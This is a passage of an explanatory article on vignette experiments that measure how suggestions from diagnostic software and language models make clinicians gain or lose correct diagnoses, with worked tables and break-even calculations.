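# How Diagnostic Suggestions Change Clinicians' Diagnoses: Evidence from Vignette Experiments

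## What happens in these experiments, and what do they measure?

Researchers have been building computer programs that suggest diagnoses since the early 1970s. These programs, called diagnostic decision support, take one patient's findings and return conditions that could explain them. A doctor or other clinician then decides what to do with the suggestions, so they affect the patient only through the clinician's judgement. The clinician may correct a wrong diagnosis after a good suggestion or drop a right one after a bad suggestion.

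Vignette experiments measure how often each of these happens. Researchers give clinicians short case descriptions, called vignettes, whose correct diagnoses only the researchers know. In the simplest version, the clinicians diagnose each case, see suggestions from a program (or from something the researchers falsely present as one), and may then change their answer. No patient is at risk, and the researchers can mark every answer, which is much harder on a hospital ward.

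### One case, answered twice

In an invented example, a vignette describes a 61-year-old man who has felt tired for six weeks, with low fevers, back pain and some weight loss. He has a faint heart murmur, and his blood tests show mild anaemia and signs of inflammation. The vignette ends there, but the researchers also know that his blood cultures later grew bacteria and that he had infective endocarditis, an infection of the inner lining of the heart, usually on the valves.

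A physician reads the vignette and writes down a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the patient's findings, often ranked by likelihood. She lists lymphoma, multiple myeloma and tuberculosis of the spine. After recording this unaided answer, she enters the findings into a diagnostic program, which displays its own ranked list with endocarditis at the top. She reconsiders the murmur and writes a second list, with endocarditis first, then lymphoma, then tuberculosis.

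A colleague gets the same vignette and immediately ranks endocarditis first. But he forgets to enter the murmur when he types the findings into the program, and it returns myeloma, lymphoma and spinal tuberculosis. He copies down those three and leaves out endocarditis, the correct diagnosis.

Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999) named these two events in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*. The first physician had a positive consultation, meaning the correct diagnosis was absent before the advice and present after it. Her colleague had a negative consultation, with the correct diagnosis present before and absent after. The correct diagnosis can also be present both times or absent both times, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts below are invented and cover 200 cases, each consisting of one clinician working through one vignette.

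| | Correct diagnosis present after advice | Correct diagnosis absent after advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Present before advice** | Kept: 80 | Negative consultation: 10 |
| **Absent before advice** | Positive consultation: 30 | Still missed: 80 |

The net gain is the number of positive consultations minus the number of negative ones, as a share of all cases. In this example it is (30 − 10) / 200, or 10%. The net gain always equals the rise in accuracy. Clinicians had the right diagnosis in 80 + 10 = 90 cases before the advice and in 80 + 30 = 110 after it, and the 80 cases they got right both times add equally to both totals. A reader who knows only the two accuracy figures can therefore work out the net gain, but not the numbers of positive and negative consultations. A different tool might produce 70 positive and 50 negative consultations in the same 200 cases. Accuracy would again rise from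 45% to 55%, but clinicians would have abandoned five times as many correct diagnoses.

The table does not record whether the advice was right. Studies that do record this can also report an adoption rate (how often clinicians who were wrong take correct advice) and a retention rate (how often clinicians who were right keep their answer despite wrong advice). Some also measure clinicians' confidence to check their calibration, which is how well their confidence matches how often they are right.

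The results also depend a good deal on what the scorers accept as "present". Friedman and colleagues checked whether the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere on the clinician's list, and separately scored the list's quality. Suppose the first physician had listed endocarditis third and then moved it up to first. The move would count as a positive consultation under a measure based only on the top diagnosis, but would not register as a change if the correct diagnosis could appear anywhere on the list.

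### The cases and the advice

Vignettes are common in health research, mostly for purposes other than testing diagnostic advice. *Development of GROVE*, which sets out a reporting guideline for vignette experiments, describes researchers varying something about the patient or the clinician, such as appearance or eye contact, to measure its effect. In experiments on diagnostic advice, researchers keep the patient the same and vary the suggestion.

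The patient in a vignette can be fictitious, but basing the case on a real patient gives graders an eventual diagnosis to score answers against. For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) chose six vignettes from 105 based on actual patients, excluding simple cases and exceedingly rare ones. They replaced technical terms that would have given the answer away with plain descriptions, so "livedo reticularis" became a purple, red, lacy rash. The cases had never been published, which matters because the language model used in the study could have been trained on published answers. Physicians named three candidate conditions, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which physicians had used the model gave points for every part.

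When the material is a fixed set of medical images, the experiment goes by the name of reader study, and the clinicians are "readers".

The advice has come from different sources. The oldest are list-making programs such as the two that Friedman and colleagues tested, Iliad and Quick Medical Reference (QMR). The user enters the findings, and the program ranks the diseases in its database by how well they fit. The tested version of Iliad covered 920 diseases and gave each an estimated probability. QMR covered 623 and rated the link between a finding and a disease on five-point scales based on rules of thumb rather than statistics.

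Image software analyzes the scan or photograph directly. Some programs mark areas that deserve a closer look. Others, called image classifiers, assign the image to a category, such as a grade of suspicion for breast cancer.

Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, respond to written language with humanlike text. A clinician can paste in a whole case and ask follow-up questions. This makes the advice harder to hold constant, because two physicians who word their questions differently may receive different answers about the same patient.

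Simulated AI avoids that problem because no AI is running. The researchers prepare the suggestions themselves and present them as a program's output. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a mammogram study in which radiologists believed that such suggestions came from a newly developed product. This kind of study measures how people respond to what they believe is AI advice, but it cannot measure how good any actual product is. It also lets researchers control the planted errors, the wrong suggestions that they insert on purpose. With a working tool, they would have to wait for mistakes, and an accurate tool might make too few to study.

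### Why the tool's own accuracy is not enough

A diagnostic program's accuracy on its own doesn't determine how accurate clinicians will be when they use it. Testing the program without clinicians takes far less work, and Friedman and colleagues complained that most earlier studies had done more or less that. Suppose that, over 100 cases, clinicians alone are right in 60 and the program alone in 80. Both are right in 50 cases, only the clinicians in 10, only the program in 30, and neither in the last 10. Clinicians who always adopt the program's answer will be right in 80 cases, and clinicians who ignore it will be right in 60. If they could always tell its good suggestions from its bad ones, they would be right in 90. If they adopted its answer only where they were right and it was wrong, they would be right in 50. The same program could therefore leave clinicians with anywhere from 50 to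 90 correct diagnoses, and only an experiment that includes clinicians can show where in that range they end up.

How a tool presents its output also matters. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) is the US medical device regulator's guidance for makers of software that marks suspicious areas on radiology images. It lists several things that may affect how clinicians perform with the software, including the size, shape and number of the marks, whether they appear during the first reading or after it, and what the clinician knows about the kinds of abnormality the software is meant to find. With list-making programs, the clinician also affects how accurate the tool is, as in the example of the forgotten murmur.

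### Following wrong advice, and missing what the tool missed

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than it deserves and to check it too little. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) traces the term to a study of pilots in a simulated flight. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) adopts a definition from the aviation literature, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a shortcut that saves them from looking for information themselves.

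The bias can produce two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the clinician follows wrong advice, for instance by wrongly diagnosing myeloma because a program ranked it first. In an error of omission, the clinician misses something because the tool did not flag it. The standard example is a radiologist who misses a tumour because software that marks possible tumours on mammograms did not mark it. The software's designers meant the marks only as an extra alert, so radiologists should examine an unmarked mammogram as carefully as they would without the software.

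Lyell and colleagues tested for errors of omission and commission in the same task, which involved prescribing rather than diagnosis. Every scenario contained one medicine that was dangerous for that patient. When the software was set to give incorrect support, it gave no alert for the dangerous medicine and a false alert for a safe one. Participants made an error of omission if they prescribed the dangerous medicine and an error of commission if they withheld the safe one.

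Errors of omission are harder to judge because a missing alert from a good tool is evidence that nothing is there. If software catches nearly all tumours, an unmarked image is less likely to contain one, and a reader is right to be somewhat reassured. The mistake is in how much weight the reader gives the missing alert. *MDEF-AI*, a 2026 proposal for evaluating clinical AI, coins the term "AI Omission Trust" for clinicians' treating a missing alert as evidence of safety without regard to how often the system misses things.

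The two kinds of error are hard to separate when a program gives a list of diagnoses. In the invented case, the program suggested three wrong conditions and omitted the right one. The second physician may have found myeloma convincing, or he may have taken the absence of endocarditis to mean that the program had ruled it out. The table records a negative consultation either way. The number of negative consultations also does not establish automation bias, since a clinician may weigh a wrong suggestion carefully and still find it persuasive, as might happen with a colleague's opinion.

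### Three ways to set up the comparison

In a before-and-after design, the same clinician answers each case unaided and then again after seeing advice. Psychologists who study advice-taking have long used this design, in which a "judge" decides and an "advisor" only gives an opinion. Friedman and colleagues used it with 216 faculty physicians, senior residents and medical students, who each worked through nine of 36 cases, first without a program and then with one. Each case yields two answers, so the researchers can fill in all four cells of the table, which neither of the other two designs allows by itself.

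The weakness is that the second answer comes after a second look at the case. Some people would spot the murmur on rereading without the program, and Friedman and colleagues had no group that reread the cases unaided. Having to commit to an answer first is also somewhat artificial. It suits a tool that clinicians consult as a second opinion, but is less informative about one that is on the screen from the start. For software of that second kind, the FDA describes a cross-over design, in which readers interpret the same images with and without the software in separate sessions. It recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that readers do not remember the images. The drawback is that a changed answer may have nothing to do with the software, since people do not always read the same image the same way twice.

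Researchers can instead randomly assign clinicians to work with or without advice. Goh and colleagues did this with 50 physicians, who had an hour for up to six vignettes. Half could use a language model as well as their usual reference sources, and the other half had only the usual sources. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average apart from the advice, and both groups look at each case under the same conditions, so this design avoids the second-look problem. It estimates the average effect of having the tool available, compared with the resources the other group had. It can't show whether individual physicians changed their minds, because nobody in the advice group recorded an unaided answer. If the two groups score the same, the physicians may have ignored the tool, or it may have helped and harmed them equally.

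The third design gives everyone advice and randomises whether it is correct. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. One group could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, while the other group's recommendations contained deliberate errors for three of the six vignettes. A gap between the groups shows that the quality of the advice affected the diagnoses.

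That gap combines the harm done by wrong advice with the benefit of correct advice. Suppose clinicians get a case right 50% of the time unaided, 80% with correct advice and 40% with wrong advice. The trial would find a gap of 40 percentage points, of which 10 are correct diagnoses lost to wrong advice and 30 are help that the clinicians given wrong advice did not receive. Researchers cannot separate the two without an unaided comparison. Lyell and colleagues had one, because each of their 120 medical students worked with correct support, with incorrect support and with none.

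Researchers can also plant errors in a before-and-after study. Goddard (2012) did this with 26 British general practitioners in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*. Each doctor wrote a prescription for 20 scenarios, saw simulated advice that was wrong 30% of the time, and could then change the prescription. This design records each change and whether the advice was right, but it needs many cases, because a doctor can abandon a right answer for a wrong suggestion only when the doctor was right at first and the advice was wrong. On average, six of the 20 scenarios carried wrong advice, so a doctor who is right half the time unaided has about three chances to make this error.

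## What did the first studies of diagnostic programs find?

The early user studies found modest gains. In the largest, by Friedman and colleagues, clinicians added the correct diagnosis to their lists about twice as often as they dropped it. A later study of a program called Isabel found a similar net gain and no lost diagnoses, although participants abandoned some useful tests.

### How the programs made their lists

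QMR grew out of INTERNIST-I, a program that covered all of general internal medicine. Other early programs covered narrow fields, and according to *INTERNIST-I, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant*, nobody had successfully adapted one for wider use. INTERNIST-I combined extensive medical knowledge with rules of thumb for forming and narrowing a differential diagnosis. QMR, Iliad and DXplain each combine a database that links diseases to findings with a method for scoring how well each disease fits the patient, and they differ mainly in the scoring.

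Iliad used Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The calculation starts from how common a disease is among similar patients and adjusts for each finding:

odds after the finding = odds before × (share of patients with the disease who have the finding ÷ share of patients without the disease who have it)

If 2% of patients like the one in the invented endocarditis case have endocarditis, the odds are 1 to 49. If 80% of patients with endocarditis have a murmur and only 10% of the others do, the patient's faint murmur multiplies the odds by eight, giving odds of 8 to 49, or a probability of about 14%. The program can repeat this for every finding and every disease and then sort the diseases by probability. If the physician forgets to enter the murmur, the probability of endocarditis stays at 2%. Multiplying the odds this way also treats each finding as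 independent evidence. Fever and raised inflammation markers tend to occur together, so counting both in full would overstate the probability of a disease that causes them.

QMR used two ratings instead of probabilities of this kind. One was for how strongly a finding suggests a disease, and the other was for how often the disease produces the finding. The two can differ a lot. For example, most patients with endocarditis have a murmur, but a murmur alone is a weak reason to suspect endocarditis because many people without it have one too. The program combined the ratings into a score for each disease, which showed which diseases fit better than others but not how probable any of them was.

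DXplain, which Massachusetts General Hospital has been developing since the 1980s, also scores diseases using stored links between diseases and findings. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent version that covers more than 2,680 diseases and whose method is only loosely probabilistic. When a patient has vague findings, such as fever and anaemia, the program favours common diseases over rare ones. Users can click on a diagnosis to see which findings support it.

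Isabel, a British web-based program for childhood illness, worked more like a search engine. Users typed a short description in ordinary medical language, and the program compared it with written descriptions of more than 5,000 diseases. It then displayed ten suggested diagnoses, without ranking them by probability. Older programs made users enter findings in a fixed vocabulary, which often took more than 15 minutes, according to Ramnarayan, Roberts and colleagues in *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*.

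### Four programs without users

In a 1994 test, researchers ran DXplain, Iliad, QMR and a fourth program, Meditel, on the same 105 cases. Ten expert clinicians had written the cases from real patients' records and had deliberately made the set difficult. The share of cases in which a program included the correct diagnosis in its list of possible diagnoses ranged from 52% to 71%. Goh and colleagues later used cases from this set in their language-model trial.

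On average, only 19% to 37% of the diagnoses on a program's list were relevant, and the programs left out more than half of the diagnoses that the experts had thought reasonable. But each program also listed about two relevant diagnoses per case that the experts had not considered.

Those two extra diagnoses are the best argument for such programs, but the irrelevant ones are the main objection. The experts who judged the lists could recognise a good suggestion among several poor ones, but it is less clear that a resident struggling with the case could. The 1994 test could not settle this because nobody used the lists to make a diagnosis.

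### QMR and Iliad in clinicians' hands

Elstein, Friedman and colleagues began with a pilot study of the diagnostic program Iliad (*Effects of a Decision Support System on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Users*, 1996). Six general internists, four residents and six medical students each worked through nine cases, first alone and then with the program. The researchers had left out the findings that would have settled the diagnosis.

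Iliad listed the correct diagnosis in only 38% of these cases, well below the range in the 1994 test, although the cases were different and the participants entered the findings themselves. Its accuracy was about midway between that of the residents and that of the more experienced internists, so some participants were using a program less accurate than they were. In more than 70% of cases, the program's output did not change the position of the correct diagnosis on the participant's list. Iliad was no more accurate when an internist used it than when a student did, which suggests that inexperience did not make people much worse at entering the findings. With only 16 participants, though, the pilot could easily have missed a difference.

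The full study added QMR and followed the same procedure with 216 participants. Friedman and colleagues recruited them at the University of Illinois at Chicago, the University of Michigan and the University of North Carolina, none of which had helped to develop either program. Each site supplied 24 faculty internists, 24 residents and 24 fourth-year medical students. After training, half of each group used Iliad and half used QMR. The 36 cases came from actual patients and were deliberately difficult. Their final diagnoses were based on definitive tests, later follow-up or autopsy.

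The researchers lost one participant's data, which left 215 people with nine cases each, or 1,935 cases in all. The correct diagnosis was on the participant's list in 764 of them (39.5%) before the consultation and in 879 (45.4%) after it. The published counts of positive and negative consultations are enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Correct diagnosis listed after advice | Correct diagnosis not listed after advice |
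|---|---|---|
| **Listed before advice** | Kept: 647 | Negative consultation: 117 |
| **Not listed before advice** | Positive consultation: 232 | Still missed: 939 |

The net gain was 115 cases, or 5.9%. In 82% of cases, the consultation did not change whether the correct diagnosis was on the list. In the rest, it added the correct diagnosis about twice as often as it removed it. The percentages are shares of all cases, so they do not give the chance that a participant who already had the correct diagnosis would lose it.

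It is not clear why participants lost 117 correct diagnoses. *Clinician performance and prominence of diagnoses*, a 2003 study of QMR by Berner, Maisiak and colleagues, points out two possibilities. The program may have displayed misleading suggestions, or participants may have overlooked or misunderstood good ones. The first problem calls for a better program, while the second may call for better training or a clearer screen.

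Friedman and colleagues also scored the quality of each list, and the mean score rose from 5.7 to 6.1. They expressed the change as Cohen's d, which divides a difference by the usual spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The effect was 0.32 overall, 0.45 for QMR and 0.20 for Iliad. QMR's advantage is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and it did not come from a larger database, since QMR covered about 300 fewer diseases than Iliad.

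Students improved more than residents and faculty did. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, a report of a later trial with British family doctors, reanalyzes Friedman's result without the students. In this reanalysis, physicians' accuracy rose from 46.4% to 50.8%, a gain of 4.4 percentage points. Subtracting the physicians from the totals gives the students an accuracy of roughly 26% before and 35% after, a gain about twice as large. Even with a program, students were much less accurate than physicians without one. The evidence that students benefited more is not strong, because the difference between the groups on the quality score was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048).

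The second look may account for some of these gains, because participants spent about 8 minutes on each case alone and another 22 with the program, according to Ramnarayan and colleagues. They gained one additional correct diagnosis for every 17 consultations, or about one for every six hours of consultation.

### Did better output lead to better diagnoses?

If the programs themselves caused the gains, clinicians should do better when the program displays better information. Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs tested this with QMR in *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance* (1999). They recruited 108 physicians from across the United States, mostly internists and family physicians, and prepared three sets of eight written cases. The sets differed in difficulty and in how good QMR's information on the cases could be.

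Physicians did better on the easier cases and on those where QMR provided more useful information. They were more likely to choose the correct diagnosis when QMR displayed it, and they could use a good suggestion even when it appeared among irrelevant ones. This partly addresses the concern about cluttered lists from the 1994 test.

The weakness is that nobody diagnosed the cases without QMR. A case that is easy for the program may also be easy for the physician, for instance because the patient has textbook symptoms, and then both would do well even if the physician ignored the program's suggestions. Sorting the cases by difficulty reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

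The 2003 study did record unaided answers. Seventy internal medicine residents, with two to four hours of training and two months of access to QMR, each diagnosed four hard cases before and after using it. Residents who already had the correct diagnosis in mind were more likely to get QMR to display it prominently. Berner and colleagues also found that the residents were strongly anchored to their first diagnoses and tended to keep them after using QMR.

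Because QMR's output depended on how the resident used it, it was not an independent second opinion like that of a colleague who had examined the patient. A resident who suspected endocarditis would be more likely to notice the murmur, enter it and explore the diseases associated with it, while one who suspected cancer might leave it out. If this happened, the program was least likely to help the residents who most needed help. Another possible explanation is that some cases were easier for both the residents and the program.

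### Isabel

Ramnarayan and colleagues ran their study of Isabel in 2002 and published it in 2006. They thought programs built for diagnostic puzzles addressed the wrong problem, because such puzzles are rare and busy clinicians also miss things in routine cases. They therefore used 24 cases that ranged from easy to hard. Each was a description of 150 to 200 words based on a child who had come to an emergency department. The 76 participants were 61 paediatricians of different grades and 15 medical students. They completed 751 case episodes, each of which was one person's attempt at one case.

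Participants read a case, typed its main features into Isabel's search box and recorded the diagnoses, tests and treatments they would consider. The program then showed ten suggestions, and participants could add items to their answers or delete them. The researchers had hidden the case by then to prevent a second look, which makes their before-and-after comparison cleaner than Friedman's. They also confirmed that every diagnosis participants added was among Isabel's suggestions. This is good evidence that Isabel prompted the additions, though participants might sometimes have reached the same diagnosis by thinking longer.

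The most likely diagnosis was on the participant's list in 507 episodes (67.5%) before the consultation and in 561 (74.7%) after it. In all 54 episodes that changed, the participant had added the diagnosis. No one dropped it, perhaps partly because participants could add a suggestion without deleting anything. For scoring, two consultant paediatricians had judged which diagnosis was most likely, so a participant could name the condition the child turned out to have and still get no credit for it if the paediatricians had thought another more probable.

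The researchers' main measure was stricter and counted an error whenever a participant left out any diagnosis that the panel considered unsafe to omit. (They call this an error of omission, but it can happen without any software.) Among the 52 participants who finished all 12 of their assigned cases, the program reduced the average number of cases with such an error from 5.5 to 5.0, which is still about two cases in five.

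Ramnarayan and colleagues compare their result with Friedman's in a way that favours Isabel. They report that Isabel reminded participants of an important diagnosis in one in eight episodes, while QMR and Iliad prompted the correct diagnosis in about one in 16. But one in 16 is close to Friedman's net gain, which is positive consultations minus negative ones. The Isabel figure also counts any important diagnosis, not just the most likely one. Counted the same way, positive consultations made up 12.0% of cases with QMR and Iliad and 7.2% with Isabel. The net gains were 5.9% and 7.2%. Even these figures come from very different cases, since participants in the Isabel study started with far fewer misses to correct.

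### What the longer lists cost

Isabel's users wrote longer lists of diagnoses, which partly explains their gains. The average list grew from 3.9 diagnoses to 5.7, and the number of irrelevant ones rose from 0.7 to 1.4 per case. Students added the most irrelevant diagnoses, going from 1.1 to 2.2, while consultants went from 0.4 to 0.7. The overall quality score rewarded lists that were focused as well as complete, so it fell for nine of the 52 participants who finished.

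An irrelevant diagnosis on a list does little harm unless someone acts on it. Participants rarely did, ordering only about one extra irrelevant or harmful test for every 11 cases.

The changes to useful tests were more worrying. After seeing the suggestions, participants added 86 important tests but dropped 64 that they had already planned, in 44 episodes. They added 58 important treatment steps and dropped 34. The absence of negative consultations therefore does not mean that the advice did no harm. Participants kept their good diagnoses but gave up some good decisions about what to do next, which a count of diagnoses does not include. Isabel listed only diagnoses and did not recommend cancelling anything. A new diagnosis may have drawn attention, and tests, away from an old one, but the study did not establish the cause.

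Isabel was much faster to use than the older programs. Participants took about 7 minutes per case in total with Isabel, against 30 with QMR and Iliad. In the second step, when they looked at the suggestions and revised their answers, they spent a median of one minute with Isabel, against 22 minutes with the older programs. Those second-step times exaggerate the difference, as Ramnarayan and colleagues acknowledge, because Isabel's users had already typed in the findings during the first step, whereas Friedman's participants did so during the second. The Isabel cases were also shorter and contained only what a doctor would know when a child first arrives, so the software may not account for all of the difference in total time.

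Several of the researchers had ties to Isabel. One was an unpaid trustee of the medical charity that funded the program, and another was a research nurse there. By the time the study appeared, Isabel had become a subscription product, and three of the eight authors, including Ramnarayan, worked for or advised the company and held stock options in it. Britain's National Health Service funded the research but had no influence on the design or analysis. Apart from the students, the participants came from Isabel's list of registered users, although only six of the 76 participants used it regularly. People who sign up for a diagnostic program may be more open to its advice than those who don't.

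### DXplain

Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues tested DXplain in 2012 with 20 first-year residents at Massachusetts General Hospital (*Impact of a Computer-Based Diagnostic Decision Support Tool on the Differential Diagnoses*). Each resident named up to three possible diagnoses for each of three cases, saw DXplain's list and answered again. The researchers had entered the case findings into DXplain themselves and picked cases in which the correct diagnosis came first on its list.

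In the hardest case, the patient had ovarian cancer, but her urinary and abdominal symptoms suggested problems in other organs. Only three residents considered ovarian cancer at first, and 13 more added it after seeing the list. The other four still left it out, although it was at the top of the screen. Four residents added the correct diagnosis in a case of colon cancer and five in a case of appendicitis. In total, 22 of 60 consultations were positive, a far higher rate than Friedman's, but the program always listed the correct diagnosis first. The study shows that most residents will accept a good suggestion, but it could not test how they respond to a bad one. All the researchers worked for the laboratory that develops DXplain and receives royalties from it.

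In a larger, randomised trial in Mexico City, *Diagnostic accuracy in Family Medicine residents using a clinical decision support system* (2018), Martinez-Franco and Sanchez-Mendiola gave 87 first-year family medicine residents a 30-case test. The 43 who could use DXplain scored 82.4% on average, and the 44 who could not scored 74.1%. Random assignment makes this better evidence of an average benefit than the 2012 study but, like Goh and colleagues' trial, it cannot show how many correct answers the residents gave up. The test was also multiple-choice, so residents only had to pick the correct diagnosis, which is easier than thinking of it, and could use DXplain to compare the options.

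More recently, Feldman and colleagues gave Friedman's 36 cases, which had never been published, to DXplain and to two language models from early 2024. With laboratory results included, DXplain had the correct diagnosis among its first 25 suggestions in 72% of cases, GPT-4 in 64% and Gemini 1.5 in 58%. Because there were so few cases, these differences could be due to chance. As in the 1994 test, no clinician used the lists to make a diagnosis.

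## How should helpful and harmful changes of mind be counted?

Positive consultations with QMR and Iliad were about twice as common as negative ones (232 versus 117), partly because there were more chances to help. Participants began without the correct diagnosis in 1,171 cases, where a consultation could help, and with it in 764, where a consultation could hurt. Calculated from the counts that Friedman and colleagues published, the rates were 19.8% of misses corrected (232 of 1,171) and 15.3% of correct diagnoses lost (117 of 764).

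Those rates differ by much less than two to one. The programs produced a net gain largely because the cases were so hard that clinicians had many wrong answers to correct. If the same rates applied to easier cases, which clinicians get right 70% of the time unaided, clinicians would correct about 6 of their 30 wrong answers in every 100 cases and lose about 11 of their 70 right ones. Their accuracy would fall by 5 percentage points. At these rates, the programs do harm on balance once clinicians are right more than about 56% of the time unaided. The rates would probably change somewhat, since a program should also do better on easier cases. Still, a net gain measured on diagnostic puzzles is a poor guide to the programs' effect in routine work.

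### Separating the advice from the response

The 15.3% covers every case in which clinicians started out right, whatever the program displayed, so it does not show how they respond to wrong advice. Measuring that requires a record of whether the advice was right each time. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) kept such a record in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. In their study, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions before and after seeing the answer of a language-model system called CORA. Some questions were about diagnosis, and others were about treatment or other matters. The published figures are detailed enough to sort all 736 answers by whether CORA's advice was right.

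| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician right at first** | 473 answers, 6 lost | 48 answers, 17 lost |
| **Physician wrong at first** | 171 answers, 110 corrected | 44 answers, none corrected |

Corrections depend on three things. The physician has to be wrong, the advice has to be right, and the physician has to take it:

gains = share initially wrong × share of those cases in which the advice is right × adoption rate

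Physicians were initially wrong in 215 of the 736 answers (29.2%). CORA was right in 171 of those 215 (79.5%), and physicians adopted its answer in 110 of the 171 (64.3%). These 110 corrections make up 14.9% of all answers, which is the product of the three percentages.

Losses work the same way, except that the physician starts out right, the advice is wrong, and the physician fails to keep the right answer:

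losses = share initially right × share of those cases in which the advice is wrong × (1 − retention rate)

Physicians were right at first in 521 answers (70.8%), and CORA was wrong in 48 of those (9.2%). Physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of the 48, a retention rate of 64.6%, and lost it in the other 17 (35.4%). Multiplying 70.8%, 9.2% and 35.4% gives the share of all answers that were losses, 2.3%.

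The physicians lost 23 correct answers in all. Six of these losses came when CORA was right. Each question had a single best answer, so CORA had picked the same option that the physician then abandoned. Wrong advice cannot explain these six switches, so some of the switching must be noise, such as a slip or an unrelated second thought. Such switches occurred in 1.3% of the 473 answers on which the physician's initial choice and CORA's were both right. Attributing all 23 losses to wrong advice would overstate its effect by about a third.

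Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, a net gain of 11.8 percentage points, and physicians corrected almost five wrong answers for each correct one they abandoned. They abandoned few correct answers mainly because CORA was seldom wrong when the physician was right. When it was, physicians abandoned more than a third of their correct answers. They would have abandoned far more with a less accurate system that they trusted just as much. The share of correct answers they kept is an imprecise estimate because it rests on only 48 answers (95% confidence interval, 51.0% to 78.4%).

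Most answers in such a study count toward neither the adoption rate nor the retention rate. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a person's first answer already matches the advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on it. In Chanda's study, the two rates together use 219 of the 736 answers.

Counting how often people follow advice does not separate helpful changes of mind from harmful ones. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and whose users follow it two-thirds of the time. If they override it exactly when it is wrong, they can be right in every case, but if they override it only when it is right, they are right in a third of cases.

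### How accurate does the advice have to be?

The two formulas can also show how good advice must be before it helps more than it harms. Let *p* be the share of cases that clinicians get right unaided, *q* the accuracy of the advice, *A* the adoption rate and *R* the retention rate. Assume for now that the advice is equally likely to be right whether or not the clinician is. Gains are then (1 − *p*) × *q* × *A*, and losses are *p* × (1 − *q*) × (1 − *R*). Setting them equal and solving for *q* gives the break-even accuracy:

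*q* = *p*(1 − *R*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *R*) + (1 − *p*)*A*]

At the adoption and retention rates in Chanda's study, clinicians who are right 71% of the time break even when the advice is right about 57% of the time. Clinicians who are right 90% of the time need advice that is right about 83% of the time to break even, because they have fewer errors to correct and more right answers to lose.

In both cases the advice can be less accurate than the clinicians and still help them, because the physicians could partly tell good advice from bad. They switched for 64% of the right suggestions that contradicted them and for 35% of the wrong ones. If clinicians switch equally often for both, *A* equals 1 − *R* and the break-even accuracy is exactly *p*, so they gain only if the adviser is more accurate than they are.

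These thresholds are rough. Across the confidence interval for the retention rate, the first threshold ranges from about 45% to 65% and the second from about 75% to 87%. Clinicians who are right 90% of the time may also respond differently from the ones in this study, perhaps by keeping their answers more often.

The assumption of independent errors is also false in this study. CORA was right on 91% of the answers that physicians got right and on 80% of those they got wrong, presumably because some questions were hard for both. If its errors had been independent, it would have offered a correct answer to about 188 initial mistakes instead of 171, and it would have contradicted about 65 correct answers instead of 48. Shared errors therefore reduced the chances to correct a mistake and the chances to mislead a physician who was right by about 17 each. Physicians took right advice more often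 than wrong advice, so they lost more corrections than they avoided errors, and ended with about five fewer correct answers than if the errors had been independent. This means that advice has to be more accurate overall to break even when it tends to be wrong on the same questions as clinicians.

The same applies to QMR, which tended to give worse advice to the residents who had missed the diagnosis, as Berner and colleagues found.

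### When the researchers choose the error rate

When researchers plant errors in advice, they choose how accurate it is, and that choice largely determines whether clinicians' accuracy rises or falls on average. The next table applies the formulas to clinicians who respond to advice as Chanda's physicians did, again assuming independent errors. Each entry is the net gain in percentage points.

| Accuracy of the advice | Clinicians right 50% of the time | Clinicians right 71% of the time | Clinicians right 90% of the time |
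|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +27 | +14 | +3 |
| 70% | +17 | +6 | −5 |
| 50% | +7 | −3 | −13 |

Clinicians in the middle column behave identically in all three rows. Yet one research team could report that AI advice improved diagnoses by 14 points, and another that it worsened them by 3, only because the teams inserted different numbers of wrong suggestions. The share of wrong advice was 30% in Goddard's prescribing study and 50% for one group in the Pakistani trial. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment in which it was also 30% (12 of the last 40 images), and warns against generalising the figures directly to practice. The average results of such studies apply to a real tool only if the tool is wrong about as often as the advice in the study.

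The retention rate is more useful outside the study because it describes what happens once wrong advice has appeared. But it, too, depends on the tool and its errors, not only on the clinicians. Some studies in Goddard's 2012 review of automation bias found that people worked more carefully with less reliable automation, so users may learn to resist a tool that is often wrong. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than a tool's own mistakes.

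Planted errors may also fall on different cases from a working tool's errors. A working tool tends to be wrong on hard cases, which many clinicians have already misdiagnosed before they see its suggestion, so they have no correct diagnosis to abandon. If researchers plant errors without regard to difficulty, more clinicians will start with a correct diagnosis that a wrong suggestion could change.

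### What counts as a change?

All of these calculations depend on what the scorers accept as correct, and accuracy can be much higher when they count the whole list rather than only the top diagnosis. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues tested a medical model built on PaLM 2, an older Google model, on 302 difficult published cases. The model listed the correct diagnosis first in 29% of cases and somewhere among its ten suggestions in 59%.

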